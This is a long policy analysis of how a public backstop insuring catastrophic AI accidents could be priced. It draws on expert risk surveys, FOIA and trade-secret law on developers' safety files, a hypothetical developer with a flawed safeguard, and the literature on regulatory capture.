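Experts who have little reason to lie still give very different answers. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience at that event, a talk at Harvard about the danger, answered a similar question, and their median response was between 40% and 60%. They had chosen to attend, so they weren't typical.

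Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of doom from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people often mean different things by doom and don't give a time frame. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose company would pay the fee, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%.

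To see what this would do to a price, suppose the survey answers referred to the $300 billion accident from the catastrophe-model example, of which the government would pay $280 billion. If the probability *P* covers a period of *T* years and the risk is the same every year, then

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

Multiplying by $280 billion gives the pure premium for the whole industry:

| Estimate | Probability | Yearly premium if it covers 100 years | Yearly premium if it covers 20 years |
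|---|---|---|---|
| Median AI researcher | 5% | $144 million | $717 million |
| Mean of AI researchers | 16.2% | $494 million | $2.5 billion |
| Harvard audience, midpoint of the median range | 50% | $1.9 billion | $9.5 billion |

The researchers' answers alone produce premiums that differ 17-fold, depending on whether officials use the median or the mean and which period they assume, since the question gave none. Trout doesn't say how the government should combine the answers, although the choice could cost developers billions. If it used the mean, a few people with extreme views could move the price. If one of fifty experts changed her answer from 5% to 99.9%, the mean would rise by 1.9 percentage points. The median would barely move, but it would also ignore a minority that might be right.

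*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that rephrasing a question can substantially change experts' answers, and that experts have no track record on this subject by which to judge them. Opinions may also have shifted in the three years since the 2023 survey.

The agency's estimate of harm could affect the fee even more than the odds. If the agency counted extinction and valued eight billion lives at $10 million each, a 5% chance of extinction over a century would imply a fee of about $41 trillion a year, effectively a ban. Trout acknowledges that no government could pay claims after extinction. For that risk, the fee would be a tax to discourage dangerous training runs, and its size would be a political decision.

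A survey would therefore leave much of the judgment with officials, who would choose the experts, write the questions and put a value on the harm. A president who wanted lower fees could get them by appointing more optimists to the panel. Drawing the panel at random from a published list would make that harder.

Independent experts could still help set the industry's total bill, because a mutual owned by the developers would have a strong incentive to understate it. The government would have to decide the period, the definition of the accident and the method of combining answers before anyone responded. Otherwise officials could look at the results and choose whichever combination gave the price they wanted.

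## The law on sharing developers' secrets with public underwriters

To judge a developer better than a survey of experts could, an underwriter needs the developer's own records. CSIS treats insurers' lack of such information as the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. Developers have reasons to hold the records back:

| What an underwriter needs | What it would learn | Whom the developer fears most |
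|---|---|---|
| Test results, including bad ones | How often safeguards fail | Plaintiffs, who could argue that the company knew |
| Security controls | How hard the model would be to steal | Spies and criminals |
| Incident reports | How close past accidents came to disaster | Regulators and plaintiffs |
| Internal forecasts | What the next model will do, and how dangerous the staff think it is | Rivals and plaintiffs |

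A federal agency can't promise developers as much secrecy as a private insurer can in a contract, because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask for the agency's records. Of the Act's nine exemptions, Exemption 4 matters most here because it covers trade secrets and confidential business information that an agency has obtained from someone outside the federal government. The Act doesn't define "confidential," and one of the leading cases on the word was about nuclear safety.

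### The nuclear operators' reports

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an antinuclear group that Ralph Nader founded, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for safety reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had given the Commission. The reports analyzed events at nuclear plants, drawing on candid comments by employees, and were separate from the Institute's ratings of the plants. The Commission refused because the Institute had supplied the reports on condition that they be kept private. The dispute lasted eight years and ended with the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992).

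Under that court's 1974 rule, business information was confidential only if releasing it would probably make such information harder for the government to get in future, or cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. By seven votes to four, the judges kept this test for information that a company has to provide. For information that a company volunteers, they asked only whether it is of a kind the company would not normally make public. They reasoned that a company required to hand over its records will do so anyway, so the government's main concern is that the records are accurate, whereas a volunteer will probably stop cooperating if the government releases its information.

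The Commission could have compelled the operators to produce the reports. The requesters argued that this left a loophole, because an agency and an industry could keep information from the public by agreeing to call its submission voluntary. They alleged that the Commission had planned much wider mandatory reporting until the Institute offered a voluntary system instead. The majority answered that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in whatever way would make the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, wrote in dissent that companies could now make a whole category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and that no judge would check whether the custom was reasonable.

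There was little evidence that secrecy made the reports more candid. An earlier panel had asked for testimony from ordinary plant workers on whether they would speak less freely without secrecy. The full court threw out that decision and relied on "common sense". The court may well have been right, since inspectors softened their written criticism when the whole industry could read it, but nobody tested the point in court.

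### Confidentiality since 2019

The distinction between voluntary and compelled disclosure would have been hard to apply to an AI backstop, because a developer that must hand over test results to get optional insurance is neither clearly volunteering them nor clearly being forced to. The Supreme Court largely removed the problem in a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for individual stores' food-stamp revenue. It held, 6–3, that business information is confidential when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

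The Supreme Court rejected the test of competitive harm and saw no good reason to give the word "confidential" two meanings, as the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains. The Institute's reports would therefore still be secret today, but information that companies are compelled to submit now gets much the same treatment as information they volunteer. At least one federal judge in Washington has applied the 1992 test for volunteered information to both kinds.

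The justices left open whether the government's assurance is necessary or only sufficient, and lower courts have taken different approaches. An assurance can be implied, for example by an agency's long practice of keeping similar records private. Companies lose the protection if an agency tells them in advance that it will publish what they submit. A backstop agency would therefore do best to issue a regulation, before it receives any documents, that specifies what it will publish and what it will keep private.

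Since 2016 an agency has also had to foresee some harm from releasing a record before it can withhold it. The Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4 describes a split among courts over what counts as harm. The federal appeals court in New York requires harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, while a trial court in California accepted the loss of privacy as enough. Companies often succeed in keeping their records secret under either standard. In August 2026 a federal judge let the Department of Agriculture withhold parts of documents that Tyson Foods had submitted to get a climate-friendly label for its beef, according to LAW.co's summary of *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026).

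Boeing's case is the most troubling for anyone who wants to check a regulator's work. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a passengers' group asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the documents it was relying on to let the plane fly again. The agency found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them. Boeing argued that even the tables of contents would help reveal its methods. The D.C. Circuit upheld the agency's decision in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023). Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen," and the agency's head had promised transparency, but neither had explicitly promised to release these documents.

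*Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, a law review article, uses the Boeing papers as an example of records the public could use to judge whether an agency is doing its job. Taxpayers behind an AI backstop would have the same complaint about lack of access. A developer could be fairly confident that rivals and journalists would never see its safety file, but because of that secrecy hardly anyone outside the agency could tell whether it had charged the developer enough.

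### When the government runs the test

Exemption 4 protects only information the government obtains from an outside "person." In 1969 a federal court in New York ruled that it did not cover the results of hearing aid tests that Veterans Administration staff had run with their own equipment, because only the hearing aids had come from outside. The ruling could matter a great deal to an AI testing institute, since a government team that attacks a commercially available model on its own computers is doing something very similar.

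Other cases favor secrecy. In 2004 a federal appeals court protected notes that inspectors made at processing plants on the weight, color and sugar content of raisins. In the Boeing case, the D.C. Circuit let the FAA withhold its own staff's comments because they would have revealed what Boeing had submitted. Results from testing an unreleased model that a developer supplied in confidence, with its safeguards switched off, seem closer to the Boeing comments than to the records in the hearing aid case, though a court might disagree.

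Contracts can narrow the gap in protection. A federal laboratory that tests a model under a cooperative research and development agreement with a company may keep the results confidential for up to five years, provided they would have been confidential had the company supplied them.

A statute written to protect developers' secrets would be safer. Congress has already passed a similar one for crop insurance. The Department of Justice lists the Federal Crop Insurance Act among the laws that exempt information from disclosure under FOIA, because it protects certain information that farmers provide. The same provision forbids the private companies that sell the policies, and their contractors, to disclose that information to the public. A law creating an AI backstop could copy the provision almost word for word, since a government insurer and private agents would again be handling the same files.

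### What the other secrecy laws leave out

Several other American regimes protect information that companies share with the government. None was designed for AI, and each has a gap that would matter to an underwriter.

| Regime | What it protects | From whom | Main gap for AI underwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examination privilege and FOIA Exemption 8 | Examination reports, ratings and related exchanges | Records requests, and plaintiffs unless a judge finds good cause | Covers only financial institutions |
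| Trade Secrets Act | Trade secrets and many other business details in federal hands | Disclosure by federal employees | Doesn't generally bind private reinsurers |
| Protected critical infrastructure information | Security information that companies volunteer | Records requests, and direct use in civil lawsuits | Excludes material submitted for a licensing decision |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Technical signs of cyberattacks, and defenses against them | Records requests, regulators, and lawsuits over the sharing itself | Excludes most safety tests and all forecasts |
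| Classified information | Information under government control whose release would damage national security | Anyone without clearance and a need to know | Few insurers could read it |

Banks have the strongest protection. Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act covers almost anything in or related to a bank examination report. A separate privilege helps keep examination material from plaintiffs. It belongs to the regulator, so a bank can't waive it, but it protects examiners' opinions better than facts. Congress has also let banks give their supervisors privileged legal documents without losing the privilege. If an AI developer gave such documents to a public underwriter, most federal appeals courts would treat the privilege as waived against everyone, though the Justice Department's guide notes a 1996 decision in Missouri that went the other way.

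In 2005 the banking agencies learned that some companies selling liability cover for directors were asking banks for their CAMELS ratings, the scores that examiners give each bank. The agencies told banks that the law forbade them to disclose the ratings. Bank supervision is an awkward model for a backstop with private partners, because its secrecy rules also keep this information from insurers.

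FOIA's exemptions only permit an agency to withhold records, but the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose protected information without legal authority. An employee who does so can lose the job and go to prison for up to a year. Before 2019, the D.C. Circuit held that the Act covered at least everything in Exemption 4. The exemption is broader now, and courts haven't settled whether the Act also covers the additional information. A company can't sue under the Act, but it can sue to stop an agency from releasing its information.

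The critical infrastructure program, created in 2002, goes further than FOIA because it limits how the government and others may use what a company submits. But it doesn't cover anything that officials rely on to grant a license. If a backstop were compulsory, admission would in effect be a license, and developers might lose this protection for their most important documents.

The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats bars federal and state officials from using what companies share to bring enforcement actions over the companies' lawful activities. Its weakness is that Congress has renewed it for only months at a time since letting it lapse on October 1, 2025 and reviving it about six weeks later. The renewal of early 2026 ran to September 30, 2026, so before sharing anything, a developer's lawyer would have to check whether Congress had extended the law again. Trout and colleagues want a long-term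 reauthorization of "CISA," which is the abbreviation for both the law and the agency that administers it, so that AI companies could have their own information-sharing center.

Officials could also classify the most dangerous results. Classification suits the few results that bear on weapons and protects against spies better than any other regime, but it would shut out most underwriters, particularly foreign ones such as Munich Re.

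### Europe and the states

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only what they strictly need and must delete it once that need ends. This rule makes sense for an investigator but is awkward for an insurer, who learns by comparing this year's file with those from the past ten years. The article lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it, but it has no similar provision for insurers.

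California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is about the closest American law comes to requiring developers to share internal forecasts. The summaries and the developers' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. Developers may redact the safety documents they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

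New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It places the office that oversees developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurance companies. The department is the only American agency likely to have both developers' incident reports and staff who know how insurers set prices, though nobody has asked it to use the two together.

Illinois requires outside audits, so one more organization will hold a copy of the developer's secrets. If a frontier AI law doesn't protect a document, Illinois and New York fall back on their general records laws, under which protection still depends on whether release would cause competitive harm. The US Supreme Court has dropped that test for federal records. The same safety report could therefore be secret under federal law but open to dispute in New York or Illinois.

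### One damaging result

Suppose a developer tells its insurer that attackers get past its safeguards against cyberattacks 20% of the time, then finds in its own tests that the rate is 40%. It gives the result to CAISI, the federal testing center. In the high estimate from the earlier cyberattack example, the higher rate would double the pure premium for the government's layer from $48 million to $96 million a year.

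The Trade Secrets Act would probably bar CAISI's staff from passing the result to a private reinsurer unless a law authorized the disclosure or the developer agreed. H.R. 9363, the bill to put CAISI into law, would have the center support information exchange with nonfederal entities. That provision seems too general to be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that an agency can authorize such disclosures by rule only if Congress has actually given it the power to do so.

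The simplest solution is to make the developer's consent a condition of cover. Sharing the result with a few underwriters shouldn't open it to the public, since the Department of Justice reads "confidential" to include information that a person shares with only a few others and doesn't expect them to publish. Once it is shared, though, only a contract would limit what the reinsurer does with it, and the reinsurer may also insure the developer's rivals.

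In a lawsuit over a cyberattack, the victim could demand the original test report directly from the developer, without going through CAISI or FOIA. If the report were a trade secret, the judge would usually limit who could read it rather than let the developer withhold it. Having lawyers commission the test wouldn't help the developer much. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over an outside firm's investigation, partly because the bank would have needed one for business reasons anyway. A developer would likewise find it hard to describe a test that its insurer requires every year as legal advice.

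Congress could create a privilege for tests that developers run for the backstop. Developers would be more candid, but victims would lose their best evidence. That loss would matter less if victims didn't have to prove fault. Under the Price-Anderson Act, victims of a severe reactor accident don't have to, so they can manage without the operator's internal documents. An AI backstop that paid victims without proof of fault could allow more secrecy than one that left them to sue for negligence.

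CAISI's parent agency, NIST, doesn't punish companies. But NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls, and CSIS reports that the Trump administration has used those controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Neither FOIA, which governs release to the public, nor the Trade Secrets Act would ordinarily stop one part of the department from giving CAISI's results to another for official use. A developer would therefore risk having those results used against it unless its agreement with CAISI ruled out such sharing. In the EU, the same office examines models and enforces the rules.

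Aviation has a better arrangement, in which FAA regulations bar the agency from using pilots' confidential reports to NASA as evidence in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. An AI version would also need an exception for imminent catastrophe, because a government would have to act on evidence that a model was about to cause one. Even a firm promise of protection wouldn't cover criminal cases. The public never saw most of Boeing's safety papers, but the company's settlement with prosecutors revealed that an employee had written that he "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)."

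It is less clear whether a listed developer must disclose the new premium. No American securities rule specifically requires companies to publish their insurance premiums, but they must disclose certain facts if they are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, $96 million is about 0.2% and hardly important in itself, but the reason for the increase might be important. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue Google's parent company for describing a security risk as hypothetical after it had already happened, and a developer that warned only that its safeguards "could" fail might face the same claim.

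Trout and colleagues also want mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, modeled on the securities rules that give a company four business days to report a cyberattack after deciding it is material. Investors would learn of an accident quickly, but perhaps not of any bad test result that came before it.

If the developer published its premium, it would reveal much of the secret. Anyone who knew that the government's layer would pay out $10 billion could divide the premium by that amount and get odds of a payout of about one in 100 a year. Banks have a similar problem, although the FDIC treats the part of a bank's premium that reflects its examiners' opinions as confidential. In the earlier example, a bank with strong accounts paid 8 basis points when the formula gave 5.4. An analyst who knew both figures could work out that examiners had downgraded the bank.

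A government could forbid developers to reveal their premiums, as banking agencies forbid banks to reveal their ratings, but it would then have to exempt developers from part of securities law. It would probably be better to publish each developer's premium and keep the test reports secret. Developers would dispute their scores more, and plaintiffs would cite the premiums in court, but taxpayers could compare premiums and ask why a company with White House connections was paying half as much as another.

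## The same developer under each arrangement

Larkfield is a hypothetical developer that could cause any of the three accidents in the catastrophe-model example: a moderate one costing $5 billion, a severe one costing $40 billion and an extreme one costing $300 billion. To keep the arithmetic simple, Larkfield alone has the odds that the example gave the whole industry. Its managers put the yearly chances at 1%, 0.2% and 0.05%, but the true chance of the extreme accident is 0.5% a year because the safeguards meant to stop people getting help to make a pathogen have a flaw. One of Larkfield's testers described the flaw in a memo, but nobody followed up.

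An assessor working for a government backstop would have to find the flaw, judge how much it matters and charge for it.

### What the flaw costs each payer

Private insurers again pay the first $500 million of a loss, an industry pool pays the rest up to $20 billion, and the government pays everything above that. Multiplying the chance of each accident by what each layer would pay gives the pure premiums:

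| Accident | Private insurers | Industry pool | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1% × $0.5 billion = $5 million | 1% × $4.5 billion = $45 million | 0 |
| Severe | 0.2% × $0.5 billion = $1 million | 0.2% × $19.5 billion = $39 million | 0.2% × $20 billion = $40 million |
| Extreme, at the managers' odds | 0.05% × $0.5 billion = $0.25 million | 0.05% × $19.5 billion = $9.75 million | 0.05% × $280 billion = $140 million |
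| **Total at the managers' odds** | **$6.25 million** | **$93.75 million** | **$180 million** |
| Extreme, at the true odds | $2.5 million | $97.5 million | $1.4 billion |
| **Total at the true odds** | **$8.5 million** | **$181.5 million** | **$1.44 billion** |

The flaw costs the government $1.26 billion a year and the private insurers $2.25 million. The insurers might not change their price. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, charging 6% to 10% of the policy limit, but that insurers would not supply coverage much above $500 million. At those rates, a $500 million policy would cost Larkfield $30 million to $50 million. That is several times the pure premium at either set of odds, so an underwriter would expect to profit without knowing which odds were right.

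Missing the flaw costs a payer the amount it would owe after the extreme accident multiplied by the error in the odds, 0.45 percentage points. If a thorough investigation of Larkfield cost $10 million a year, it would pay for itself only for someone who stood to lose more than $2.2 billion in that accident.

Trout's preferred law would require about $2 billion or more of catastrophe cover from each frontier developer, which comes close. But all three accidents would use up a $2 billion policy, so its pure premium would rise from $25 million to $34 million, the same 36% as before. A larger first layer gives the insurer more reason to look for the flaw, but the government still couldn't learn much from the price.

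Trout has a reasonable answer to part of this. He argues that beyond some level of damage, companies and insurers would hardly take more care if the possible loss were larger, so a high limit on liability needn't make anyone careless. This holds when one precaution prevents both small and large accidents, as better containment of models might. But Larkfield's flaw wouldn't cause small accidents. At the managers' odds, 80% of the insurers' expected loss comes from the moderate accident, so they would send their engineers to prevent that one.

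### Who would do what

| Arrangement | Admits Larkfield | Sets a price | Monitors | Adds up losses across customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style regulator | The regulator, by license | A private pool, for the first layer only | Resident inspectors | Nobody |
| Developers' mutual | The mutual | The mutual, for the industry's layer | Its engineers | The mutual, up to $20 billion |
| Bank-style examiners | A public insurer | A formula that uses examiners' scores | Examiners | The public insurer, roughly, through the size of its fund |
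| Servicing agent | The government | The government | The agent or officials | The government |
| Safety institute | Nobody | Nobody | Testers, mostly by agreement | Nobody |
| Specialist insurer with a verifier | The insurer | The insurer, up to about $50 million | Outside testers | Nobody, since insurers try to exclude such losses |
| Catastrophe modelers | Nobody | Nobody, though they estimate the expected loss | Nobody | The modelers |
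| Expert survey | A public agency | The agency, from the experts' odds | Nobody | The agency, as part of its estimate of harm |

Resident inspectors and a mutual's engineers have the best chance of seeing the memo, because they work inside the company. Under the nuclear model, an inspector would record the flaw and might order Larkfield to fix it. The government's charge would stay at zero, because nobody in that system prices the top layer.

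In a mutual, Larkfield's rivals would know where to look for the flaw and would have a reason to point it out. If the five members shared the pool's losses equally, leaving the flaw out of Larkfield's premium would cost each rival about $17.5 million a year. But if all five had the same flaw, they would all save money by ignoring it.

Examiners might well find the flaw and lower Larkfield's score. At the FDIC, a downgrade in composite rating from 2 to 3 raises a bank's minimum rate by 60%. The same increase would take Larkfield's bill from $180 million to $288 million, when it should rise eightfold, to $1.44 billion. Even the FDIC's highest initial rate is only 6.4 times its lowest.

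A safety institute is likely to test for this kind of flaw, provided Larkfield hands over the version its customers use. The institute would then report a poor grade but no probability of an accident. A specialist insurer and its verifier could honestly pass Larkfield if their criteria covered only everyday failures such as wrong answers and leaked data. Modelers would need someone to supply the chance of the extreme accident, and the easiest figure to get would be the managers' 0.05%.

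The survey would dilute an accurate estimate by averaging it with uninformed ones. Suppose one of fifty experts works at Larkfield, has read the memo and reports 0.5%, while the others, who have not seen it, report 0.05%. That one answer raises the average by 0.009 percentage points, which adds about $25 million to the bill, or 2% of the shortfall.

A servicing agent on a fixed fee could learn about the flaw and lose nothing by keeping quiet. If the agent could choose which risks to keep, it would leave Larkfield's to the government.

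| Arrangement | Technical capacity | Conflict of interest | Danger of capture | Likeliest error over Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style regulator | High, after decades of investment | Mild: industry fees | High: certain costs to a familiar company against uncertain danger, and pressure from the White House | Finds the flaw and charges nothing |
| Developers' mutual | Highest | Mild when ranking members, severe when setting the total | The industry already owns it | Ranks Larkfield correctly and underrates everyone |
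| Bank-style examiners | High on finances, low on models | Mild | Moderate: lenient local officials, lobbying over definitions | Raises the price too little and too late |
| Servicing agent | High on claims, low on models | Depends on the contract | Moderate: lobbying over the contract | Leaves the risk with the government |
| Safety institute | High on tests, low on odds | Mild: future jobs, national industry | High if politicians direct the testers | Reports the flaw without odds |
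| Specialist insurer with a verifier | High on frequent failures | Mild for the insurer within its limit, severe for a verifier that Larkfield pays | Moderate, through the licensing office | Misses the flaw |
| Catastrophe modelers | High on adding up losses | Moderate: their customers want particular answers | Moderate: insurers dominate the official committees | Builds a detailed loss curve on the managers' guess |
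| Expert survey | Depends on the panel | Severe for developers' staff | High: officials choose the panel | Averages the flaw away |

### Public tests and a private slice

The institute is weak at turning test results into a price, which insurers do routinely. Trout and colleagues propose giving insurers summary scores from secret government tests. Larkfield would get a bad score, and insurers covering only the first layer of its losses would perhaps add $2 million to its premium. They would have to cover part of the top layer too for their price to be useful to the government.

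The terrorism program makes insurers bear 20% of their losses above the deductible, and Carpenter and colleagues say this kind of stake gives them a reason to price correctly. A 20% share of Larkfield's top layer would be $56 billion, which no group of insurers would accept. Smaller shares look like this:

| Private share of the top layer | Most it could pay | Pure premium at the managers' odds | Pure premium at the true odds |
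|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.8 billion | $1.8 million | $14.4 million |
| 0.1% | $280 million | $180,000 | $1.44 million |

Missing the flaw would cost the holder of the 1% share $12.6 million a year, enough to justify a $10 million investigation. But at $2.8 billion, that share is more than five times the point at which Trout expects supply to fail. The 0.1% share might find a buyer, but missing the flaw would cost that buyer only $1.26 million a year, so they would never pay for the investigation. If public testers had already done the work, the buyer would only need to read the results. Bad results would raise the pure premium eightfold, so competing bids should move noticeably.

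Such bids would again be more useful for comparing developers, or Larkfield before and after a test, than for estimating odds. Trout's evidence that insurers judged reactor accidents better than the government did comes from a 1981 study that inferred the odds from premiums. The same calculation with today's average reactor premium gives odds of about one in 450, roughly forty times the Commission's estimate. Much of that gap probably exists because premiums also cover capital and profit, and the same margin may have inflated the 1981 figure, unless the study allowed for it.

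Catastrophe bonds are another way to sell part of the risk. Trout and colleagues point out that they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and that somebody has to assess the developer before anyone can sell one. Public tests would help with the assessment but not with the shortage of money.

### Two assessors

A second assessor could catch what the first one missed or chose to overlook. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that splitting oversight between regulators limits what each can offer the industry, which makes a corrupt deal harder to strike. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's closing chapter in a 2014 book on regulatory capture, contrasts this with Nolan McCarty's finding that in very complex industries, such as finance, the problem may be too little expertise. Dividing the experts among agencies could leave each one more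 dependent on the industry.

McCarty's warning seems more relevant to frontier AI. Suppose a team of forty testers would miss a flaw like Larkfield's 30% of the time, and two teams of twenty would each miss it half the time. If the two teams' mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it 25% of the time. If both relied on the same documents from Larkfield, that figure could approach 50%. Based on these numbers, which are guesses, a second team seems worth having only if it brings new staff or new sources of information.

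Nuclear insurance offers limited evidence that separate assessors can agree for good reasons. According to Trout, the engineering ratings that American Nuclear Insurers gives reactors correlate with the Commission's reports and with the operators' usually private safety index. Some of the agreement with the Commission is automatic, since the insurers count a plant's regulatory record. The agreement with the operators' index is stronger evidence, though all three may reflect the same operating data.

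A cheaper option comes from James Kwak, a contributor to the 2014 book, who suggests that agencies employ permanent "devil's advocates." For a backstop, these could be a few testers with full access to Larkfield's files whose job is to argue that its price is too low, because Larkfield's lawyers will already be arguing that it is too high.

### Published reasons

The government could also publish a short explanation of each price. Steven Croley, whose 2008 book Moss and Carpenter discuss, found that open procedures help weaker groups more than strong ones, because companies and members of Congress can follow an agency's work anyway. In Larkfield's case, the government might explain that a failed test of a safeguard against biological misuse had added $1.26 billion to the bill. Officials would have to withhold the details until Larkfield had fixed the flaw, to avoid alerting people who might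 exploit it.

Reasons also give a court something to review. Elizabeth Magill, another contributor, considers judicial review a useful check because judges have lifetime tenure and are good at noticing decisions based on weak evidence. But someone with the right to sue has to bring the case. Larkfield would sue if its price were too high, but the losers from a low price would be taxpayers, and American courts rarely let people sue merely as taxpayers. Rivals would have a better claim if the government fixed the total the industry pays and divided it among developers, because Larkfield's discount would then raise their bills. Congress could also give a public advocate the right to challenge a low price. Research in the same book finds that consumer advocates do best when they are expert, focused and widely seen as legitimate.

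### Which safeguards against capture have worked

If Larkfield's price stays at $180 million after the tests, the reason might be capture, but it might also be ignorance. According to The Regulatory Review, Carpenter and David Moss, a professor at Harvard Business School, call it capture only when policy repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and the industry intends this and acts to bring it about. Sidney Shapiro, a law professor on the same panel, thought that frequent decisions in the industry's favor at least raise an inference of capture. That inference would be weak for a backstop, because an honest agency that got most of its information from developers would also tend to undercharge them.

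Carpenter and Moss complain in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars have often treated plausible claims of capture as proven. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a client, advising him to leave the new federal railroad commission alone because it would come to see things the railroads' way. Historians have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, though it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

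They also separate weak capture, which makes a policy worse than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it worse than having no policy. In a simplified form of their formula,

net benefit = *B* − *K* − *C*

where *B* is the policy's benefit, *K* its cost and *C* the damage that capture does. Suppose a backstop's safety conditions prevent $2 billion of expected harm a year and the scheme costs $100 million to run. If developers had lobbied the flaw out of Larkfield's price, and the missing $1.26 billion counts as a loss to the public, the public would still be $640 million better off. If the conditions prevented only $1 billion of harm, it would be $360 million worse off. In the first case officials should repair the scheme, and in the second they should consider abolishing it.

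An inspector general trying to tell capture from ignorance would need a record of the staff's first estimate, the final price and every meeting held between them. A clear legal standard would also help. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to judge whether an industry has distorted a policy is to compare the policy with the statute's purpose. If Congress never says whether the charge should cover the government's expected loss, nobody can show that a price of $180 million departs from what Congress intended.

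An agency's own expertise is the safeguard with the most relevant support. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three public health agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies had kept more independence from their industries, which he attributes partly to their scientific skill. But the four agencies differ in many other ways, and gun dealers have unusually strong political allies. Cuéllar's finding still fits McCarty's advice that officials in complex fields need careers that don't depend on the industry, careers the AI institutes can hardly offer yet.

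Publicity has a better-documented record, but it would help a backstop less. Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, over the chemical industry's objections, after the national press covered the contamination at Love Canal in New York. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that mine safety regulators became more aggressive after well-publicized disasters. But a backstop has to charge Larkfield properly before a disaster, so the pressure would have to come from press coverage of near misses, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which are less shocking.

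In a study of the Department of Transportation, Susan Webb Yackee found that comments from state and local officials may counterbalance those from business. New York's financial regulator, which has access to developers' incident reports, could do the same for AI.

White House review of agency decisions looks less suitable. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz favor it because the reviewing office deals with every industry, which makes it hard for any one industry to capture. They would extend it to cases where an agency fails to act, which would include leaving Larkfield's price unchanged. But in the cases of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and CAISI, the pressure that worried critics came from the White House itself.

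A panel of outside experts could look independent and still share the industry's assumptions. Luigi Zingales asks whether special interests can capture academic economists, and the same question applies to AI researchers who depend on developers for grants, computing power or future jobs.

Moss and Carpenter believe that many American agencies have "surprisingly strong immune systems" and that strong capture is rare, but they admit that research on preventing capture is at an early stage. Much of their evidence is case studies. Philip Wallach, who reviewed the book in Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?*, praised the contributions but called capture "a rather undisciplined political idea" and expected the book to have more influence among people who never open it. Their optimism may apply less well to AI. A drug regulator hears from patients, doctors and hundreds of competing companies,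 while the people Larkfield's extreme accident would harm don't yet know that they would be affected.

### Designs that need less expertise

If nobody can estimate the chance of the extreme accident, the government could wait and collect from developers afterwards. If it paid out $280 billion, it could recover $56 billion from each of five developers, or $5.6 billion a year each for ten years. Trout and colleagues discuss a similar rule, in which the rest of the industry pays what a bankrupt developer can't. They think it would encourage developers to police one another.

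Such a rule would work well for the moderate accident, where the industry would owe $4.5 billion. After the extreme accident, the industry would owe the money when it could least afford to pay. If Larkfield went bankrupt, the other four developers would owe $70 billion each while investors were selling shares in them. According to the same report, a catastrophic AI failure could set off a wider market collapse, and the leading AI-related companies account for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. The government would probably have to forgive part of the debt or pass it on to the developers' customers.

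A fixed tax would at least raise money before a disaster, but Larkfield would owe the same amount whether or not it fixed the flaw. American oil companies pay a per-barrel tax into a fund for oil spills. Trout expects funds like this to produce the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

The government could also promise less. If, like the terrorism program, it paid nothing toward losses above $100 billion, the pure premium for its layer would be $80 million at the managers' odds and $440 million at the true ones. The larger premium would be 5.5 times the smaller, down from eight times, but victims of the extreme accident would bear $200 billion of the losses. Congress would then face enormous pressure to pay them anyway.

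The most promising of these designs replaces some of the pricing with conditions. Just as cyber insurers require certain security controls, a backstop could give Larkfield thirty days to repair its safeguard. Testers would have to show that the flaw exists and later that it's gone, which they know how to do, and nobody would have to estimate how much it raised the chance of a catastrophe. If cover were compulsory, missing the deadline would force Larkfield to stop selling the model, so Congress would need to specify who may impose such a condition and how quickly a court must hear an appeal. The government would still need to price the risk from flaws that no tester has found.
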